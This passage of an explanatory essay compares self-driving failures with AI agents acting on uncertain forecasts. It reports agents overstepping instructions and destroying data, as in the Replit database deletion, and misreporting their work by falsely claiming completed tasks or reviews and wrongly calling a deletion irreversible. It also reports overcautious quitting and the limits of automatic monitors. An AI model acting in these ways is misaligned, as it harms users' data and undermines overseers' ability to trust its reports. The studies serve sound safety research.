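2. The model chooses among the letters, and the system records the probability it gives to each. Comparing single letters avoids penalising an option for being long.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability is above a cut-off. Conformal prediction sets the cut-off from past cases with known answers.
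4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and the person halts the robot if the right option is missing.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.2. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks. If it gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and less than 0.2 to everything else, the robot acts. Like other conformal methods, this one doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate.

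If the right option is in the set at least 85% of the time, and people always answer correctly, the robot chooses correctly at least 85% of the time. Ren and colleagues use 400 calibration examples and tighten the cut-off so that the 85% rate holds for 99% of calibration sets, which guards against an unlucky one.

The extension to tasks with several steps avoids having to combine the probabilities from each step. For each past task, it takes the lowest probability that the model gave to the right option at any step, and it sets the cut-off from these lowest values. If a new task's lowest value meets the cut-off, the right option is in the set at every step. The guarantee therefore covers the whole task, whether the steps fail independently or together.

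Ren and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. Over 50 trials, it completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method, which added options until their stated probabilities summed to a set threshold, had the same planning success but asked at 72% of steps.

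In the kitchen, the robot's plans were right 87% of the time, above the 85% target, but it completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers only the choice of action and assumes that the robot can see the objects and carry out its choice. When the team replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, planning success stayed at 87%, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. As long as the new tasks resemble the old ones, a worse language model therefore leads to more questions for the user rather than more planning errors.

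KnowNo also relies on the person to answer correctly, and people can make mistakes. In Austin, a wrong answer from a Waymo remote assistant sent a car past a school bus. KnowNo also uses the same cut-off regardless of the stakes, whether the robot is choosing between two plastic bowls or making a choice that could start a fire.

Later work has applied help-seeking to software. Lin and colleagues cite coding agents that ask about ambiguous instructions and agents that withhold high-risk actions, but still list conformal guarantees for long runs as an open problem. KnowNo needs hundreds of complete tasks with a known right answer at each step. Collecting these is easy for sorting toy food but hard for open-ended programming, where many commands may be right and the agent's own actions determine what it faces next.

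### How often deployed agents ask

The best usage data come from Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to a summary posted by CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, the agent stops to ask for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupt it. According to a figure caption reproduced by MarketNews, the sample was 500,000 interactive sessions, and the agent's questions increase faster with complexity than people's interruptions do.

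An agent aware of its limits would ask more on harder tasks, but an agent can also stop to offer a choice when it has no doubt about the facts. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?* reports that offering a choice of approaches was the most common reason for stopping, at 35%, while clarifying vague requests accounted for 13%. The figures also leave out the most important cases, in which the agent should have asked but went ahead.

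These questions matter more as people check agents' actions less. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Experienced users do so in over 40%, and they also interrupt more often.

Tests that count the failures agents miss are less reassuring. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports how browser agents performed on websites that researchers had altered to make tasks harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared the task complete in 99% to 100% of runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those runs, respectively, had failed. These rates therefore don't describe ordinary browsing, but they show that an agent can claim success less often without its claims becoming more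 reliable.

Agents also leave doubts out of their reports. The Tara Research Team (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs the agent didn't read every file, and in 80.4% of those runs it either claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. This made about 55% of reviews misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. The agent didn't need to estimate a probability to report the gap, because its record showed which files it had opened.

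Agents can also notice a mistake and still fail to recover from it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that programming agents often miss their own errors but recover because they get detailed feedback from the software environment. Agents that operate a computer through its screen tend to notice their errors but stay stuck. Some runs that counted as successes included irreversible destructive actions.

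### Assumptions that destroyed data

In one of the altered browser tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item to Amazon and received a forged success message that the researchers had set up. The agent declared the job finished without opening the order to check whether its status had changed.

The same omission destroyed real files in July 2025. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, and asked it to move the contents of a folder into a new one. By his account, the command to create that folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked. When Windows moves a file to a folder that doesn't exist, it renames the file to the folder's name, so each file overwrote the one before and only the last was left.

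Every move depended on the assumption that the folder existed. The agent could have tested that assumption by listing the directory once before the first move. More confidence in the individual commands would not have helped, because the later commands did exactly what Windows specifies.

In the same month, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it then deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent later wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty query results. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour whether or not the account is true.

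The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. This time the agent had mistaken a reversible step for an irreversible one. If Lemkin had believed it, he would have lost data he could still recover. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a development database could not delete a live one.

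## Which lessons from driving hold for AI agents

An AI agent tidying a folder and a car approaching a driveway have little in common, but both must act on uncertain forecasts. The argument for applying the lessons of driving to AI agents has three premises: many driving failures arose at the step where software turned a forecast into an action, AI agents also turn forecasts into actions, and they can use the same remedies.

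### What went wrong in the cars

The driving record supports only part of the argument. Several failures did come from how the software acted on its predictions. Waymo's cars drove past school buses because a change in predictions triggered a rule that took priority over staying stopped, and another Waymo car slowed for flood water when it should have stopped. But other failures came from the predictions themselves, and no rule for choosing actions can account for a possibility that the forecast leaves out. In Tempe, Uber's software never considered that the woman might be crossing, and in Phoenix, Waymo's software mispredicted how a towed pickup would move.

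Engineers therefore need to test two things separately: how good the forecast is, and what the system does with it.

### How AI agents use forecasts

AI agents make the same kind of mistake. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. It treated the most likely match as certain, though the job could have belonged to someone else. Asking the user which job they meant would have been a small inconvenience compared with deleting a colleague's work.

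Many driving planners are fixed programs that apply the same formula to every forecast, but a language model has no such formula, so it can ignore or misread a good forecast.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether risk forecasts help agents. A language model predicted the consequences of an agent's proposed actions. In one setting, the agent could consult these forecasts. In another, the forecasts could block an action until the agent revised it. The table gives scores out of 100 on digital office tasks. The safety score measures how well agents kept within limits on tools, data and information sharing.

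| Model | Safety: no forecast | Safety: optional forecast | Safety: forecast can block | Completion: no forecast | Completion: forecast can block |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Optional forecasts lowered the safety score for two models and raised it for two. Forecasts that could block actions raised the score for all four, but three models completed less of their work, and the agents used 6.3 times as many tokens. In a simulated household, blocking actions led to a slight or moderate drop in the share of tasks that three of the models finished safely, while Gemini's share rose from 20% to 33%.

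Some of the gain did not depend on the forecasts' content. When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen irrelevant text instead, its safety score rose another 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. With fully inverted forecasts, Qwen scored 90 for safety and only 14 for completion. An agent can break few rules because it gets little done, so a safety score is not very informative without a completion score.

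Better information about single actions did not solve the problem either. The team tried each of Qwen's proposed actions in an isolated copy of the environment and reported the real result, but the safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts. In one run, an agent took a forecast of zero risk as reassurance and went ahead without checking further. Forecasts also tended to miss more of the risky cases beyond the next step, even when their overall accuracy did not drop much.

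### What software can undo

A car can't test a manoeuvre on a copy of the street or undo a collision, but a software agent can often test its actions on a copy and undo the harmful ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a file system that holds every change an agent makes in a separate layer and takes a snapshot after each command. The agent sees which files the command changed and can return to an earlier snapshot. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and decides whether to apply them to the real files.

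In a test of this approach on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, about 99% of the time, and interrupted users less. Eleven tasks is a small test, but the idea is sound because the agent only has to recognise the damage afterwards, not predict it.

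Being able to undo a change reduces the harm from a mistake without changing its probability. If a deletion has a 5% chance of being wrong and permanently losing the file has a penalty of 1000, the expected loss is 50. If the agent can restore the file with a penalty of only 2, the expected loss is 0.1, and the agent can reasonably go ahead.

Most agents don't yet work under such protection. Zhong and colleagues also studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the cases of harm or demonstrated attack where the outcome was clear, 40% involved some permanent loss. In 42%, the harm reached outside the project folder, where ordinary version control would not have recorded it. People are more likely to report serious losses, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. Some actions also can't be undone, such as reading a password or sending a payment. YoloFS therefore asks permission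 before an agent reads sensitive files, instead of relying on a later review.

### Costs nobody has listed

Other differences make the lessons from driving harder to apply to AI agents. A self-driving car chooses among speeds and paths, and engineers can list most of the bad outcomes and roughly rank them. An AI agent can write almost any command, and nobody has set a penalty for outcomes such as overwriting a colleague's notes or sending a tactless email.

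*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a careful rule under which an agent acts on stored information only if the expected loss is low, acting is no worse than abstaining, and the probability of a serious loss is below a limit. Otherwise, the agent abstains, or checks the information if the benefit justifies the resources used.

Suppose an agent's notes give the address of a test database that it has to wipe. There is a 2% chance that the address now belongs to the live database. Wiping the live database has a loss of 500, so wiping without checking has an expected loss of 10. Abstaining has a loss of 5, and checking which database is at the address has a loss of 0.1. If the agent checks first and abstains only if the database is live, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.2, so it should check. This calculation is easy once someone has supplied the loss of 500 for wiping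 the live database.

Feedback is also slower for AI agents. A self-driving car detects within seconds whether another driver pulled out. Among the reports that recorded when users noticed harm, users noticed only later in about 10%, and in 8% they were still unaware when someone else reported the problem. An agent can't replan to correct a mistake that nobody has noticed, and developers can't check its calibration without knowing the outcomes.

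### Scaling an action to its forecast

An agent can sometimes take a smaller version of an action when its forecast is less reliable. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, does this for repeated bets. If a bet pays r times the stake with probability p and otherwise loses the stake, the rule stakes this fraction of the bettor's funds:

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

At even odds, r is 1 and f is 2p − 1. An agent that estimates a 60% chance of winning therefore stakes 20%. Each win multiplies its funds by 1.2 and each loss multiplies them by 0.8. If the true chance is 55%, the long-run growth rate is

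0.55 · ln 1.2 + 0.45 · ln 0.8 ≈ −0.0001

or about zero per bet. A 10% stake would grow the funds by about 0.5% per bet.

| True chance of winning | Growth per bet with a 20% stake | Growth per bet with a 10% stake |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 55% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 50% | −2.0% | −0.5% |

Halving the stake gives up a quarter of the growth if the estimate is right, and avoids three quarters of the loss if the bet has no advantage. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) explain in *KellyBench* that growth depends on whether the agent's probabilities are closer to the truth than those implied by the odds. Here the true probability is midway between the agent's 60% and the 50% implied by even odds, so the agent gains almost nothing.

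An agent should shrink its stake if its estimates tend to be too high, but uncertainty alone is not always a reason to. For any fixed stake, the growth rate is linear in p, so if the true chance is equally likely to be 55% or 65%, the best stake is still 20%, as it would be if the chance were known to be 60%. The agent's estimates are likely to be too high on the bets it takes, because it bets where its own estimate looks favourable, which is the optimizer's curse again. If its 60% bets win 55% of the time, it should treat them as 55% bets and stake 10%.

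An agent that can write code for the Kelly rule may still not use it. Grady and colleagues had five language models bet through a simulated 2023–24 season of English football, five times each. All five lost money on average, with losses ranging from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5. In 7 of the 25 runs, the agent wrote this code but never used it to place bets. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct version, then accidentally bet 98% of its remaining funds on a single match.

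Poor forecasts were the main cause of the losses, and the bookmakers' margin of about 5% made profit even harder. Good staking would mostly have reduced the losses. In one run, GPT-5.4 limited its losses by concluding that it could not beat the odds and cutting its bets to pennies. Stronger models have appeared since, but it is worth testing whether they also write rules and then fail to apply them.

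The rule also assumes that losses compound and that the agent can choose the size of its action. With a 55% chance of winning, a 20% stake produces higher average funds than a 10% stake, but only because of a few lucky runs with very large gains. The typical run gains nothing. An agent can often start with a small action, such as changing 10 records out of 1,000 and checking them before continuing, though some actions, such as deleting a file, can't be done in part.

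### Planning for the worst plausible explanation

Some researchers argue for more caution. An agent may not know which of several explanations of its situation is right, so they think it should choose an action that would be acceptable even if the worst plausible explanation were true.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that does so:

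1. It assigns a probability to every model of the world it can represent, and updates these by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their total exceeds a chosen level β.
3. It rates each policy by its expected reward in whichever of those models is worst for it, and prefers the policy with the highest rating.
4. It hands the decision to a mentor, such as a person, if every policy might be worth nothing. It may also do so if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

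Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete a folder. It estimates a 90% chance that the folder holds spare copies, an 8% chance that a colleague is using it, and a 2% chance that it holds the only copies. If β is 95%, the agent plans for only the first two possibilities. Raising β to 99% makes it plan for all three, and deleting the folder then looks much worse.

Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent probably won't be the first to cause an event that has never happened, provided it can recognise the event using its models. The probability that it will is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the agent's initial probability for a model in which the world behaves normally until the event and then all reward stops forever. While that model remains in the set, the agent treats causing the event as worthless. If w is one in 10,000, a β of 0.999999 limits the risk to 1%.

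Cohen and Hutter's proposal doesn't require developers to describe the catastrophe in advance, so it handles harms that nobody listed better than any other proposal here. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. However, Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for a rich set of models and no limit on how long the learning takes. Their theorem also applies to useful novelties as much as to disasters.

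*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a guard that checks another system's actions. The guard ranks theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks an action if the probability of harm is above a limit under any of the theories it kept.

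For example, three theories might have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and predict a 0.1%, 0.2% and 10% chance of harm, respectively. The weighted average is 0.62%, so a guard that used the average and a 1% limit would allow the action. With α at 0.01, the cautious guard keeps all three theories and blocks the action. With α at 0.1, it drops the third theory and allows the action.

If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guard never underestimates the risk. Bengio and colleagues tested the guard in a game with ten possible actions, where too large a reward caused an explosion. The agent began with 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee would need α below about one in 20,000. The guard rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, leaving the agent with little reward, and explosions were frequent when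 α was close to one. At values in between, the guard did about as well as one that used the average. The team lists limiting overcaution as an open problem.

Asking for help can reduce this conflict, but only under some conditions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an agent must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often and remain safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this safety result to agents whose actions permanently change their environment, if the agent can apply what it learns to similar situations. But an agent with open-ended tasks may often face situations unlike any it has asked about.

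A cruder kind of caution, quitting when unsure, worked well in simulation. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models that were told to quit whenever they could not rule out harm or needed more information. Over 144 risky, vaguely worded tasks, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score more than doubled, but it quit 72% of the tasks. GPT-5 quit only 12%, and its safety score still rose by 0.33. The small loss of helpfulness may not carry over to ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks where quitting was often right and another language model did the scoring.

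### The cost of asking too often

The opposing view is that an agent that keeps refusing or asking is not very useful, and that people stop reading its questions when it asks too often. Recent evidence strongly supports the second point. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. In a controlled study, the company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one ordinary request with one for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% blocked it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

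An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But human review would be a weak safeguard even if its figure were much higher. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar requests, especially under time pressure.

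Asking a reviewer to check fewer commands can therefore catch more of the dangerous ones. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous. A tired reviewer who sees all 1,000 and catches 5% of the dangerous ones stops 0.5 on average. If a filter passes on only 20 commands, including 8 of the dangerous ones, a fresher reviewer who catches 17% stops about 1.4. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a model of reviewer fatigue, not a study of real reviewers. Stopping 1.4 out of 10 is still poor, which is a reason to rely more on undo and automatic checks.

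People may oversee an agent better when it asks about something larger than a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Users probably reject some plans more out of taste than vigilance, but the rejections show that people are reading the plans.

Caution also does less harm when the agent can recover from a false alarm. When Claude Code's automatic check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. It can also ask the user for permission, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. In an earlier test by Anthropic, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and the agent usually needed just one retry. Like easing off at the driveway, blocking an action is a mild response that makes sense even when the probability of harm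 is low. The check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, so it can't replace careful review where a mistake would be very harmful.

### Habits worth copying

Uber's software erased the evidence of the woman's movement whenever it reclassified her. An AI agent should keep the alternatives when it settles on one explanation. In the "cancel my job" example, it could list both plausible jobs and look up who owns them. It should store these possibilities outside the conversation, because agents lose information in long sessions. In 28 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent broke an instruction that had dropped out of its working context when software condensed the session.

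The Cruise car that hit a bus relied on an old assumption even though it could detect the bus slowing. AI agents have the same fault. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found that even capable web agents often continued on outdated assumptions after a user changed the request partway through. However, other drivers rarely try to deceive a car, whereas attackers plant instructions in web pages and files for agents to read. A new observation should therefore be able to change what an agent believes about a file, but not what its user has allowed it to do.

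Waymo's school-bus fault appeared after an update to its predictions. Developers should therefore retest an agent's behaviour after changing its forecaster or its safety checks. Old logs are not enough, because an agent blocked by a new check may try something else, which no log recorded without that check will contain. *agent-risk* (2026) describes saving the state of the environment before high-risk steps, then restarting the agent from those points with the new check in place. This method estimated the probability of harm to within 0.015 of the result in live tests, with 15% as many calls to the agent. Car makers can only approximate it because they can't return a real street and its drivers to an earlier state.

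Copies of an agent will make many of the same errors, as two Waymo cars did when they hit the same pickup. A second copy that reads the first one's reasoning is a particularly weak check, because it can accept the same bad argument. Claude Code's automatic check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. This removes one source of shared error, but the check uses a model from the same developer and may still miss some of the same problems as the agent.

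The fallback needs as much thought as any other action. Driving at least has a common term for a safe stop, the minimal risk condition, but *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that this concept is based on the assumption that less movement means less risk. *Automated vehicles* (2026) adds that a car stopped safely on the shoulder can become unsafe as traffic changes.

AI agents have no agreed equivalent. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, offers a reasonable starting point for interruptions: hold or cancel queued operations, save a checkpoint, report the state of the work and wait for permission to resume. That suits an agent copying files, but an agent that stops halfway through a database change could leave a service broken. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) notes that abstaining can itself be risky, and that an agent then needs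 a conservative default action. Developers can choose this action before the task begins. For example, an agent updating 1,000 customer records could finish the record it is on, leave the rest alone and report which ones it changed.
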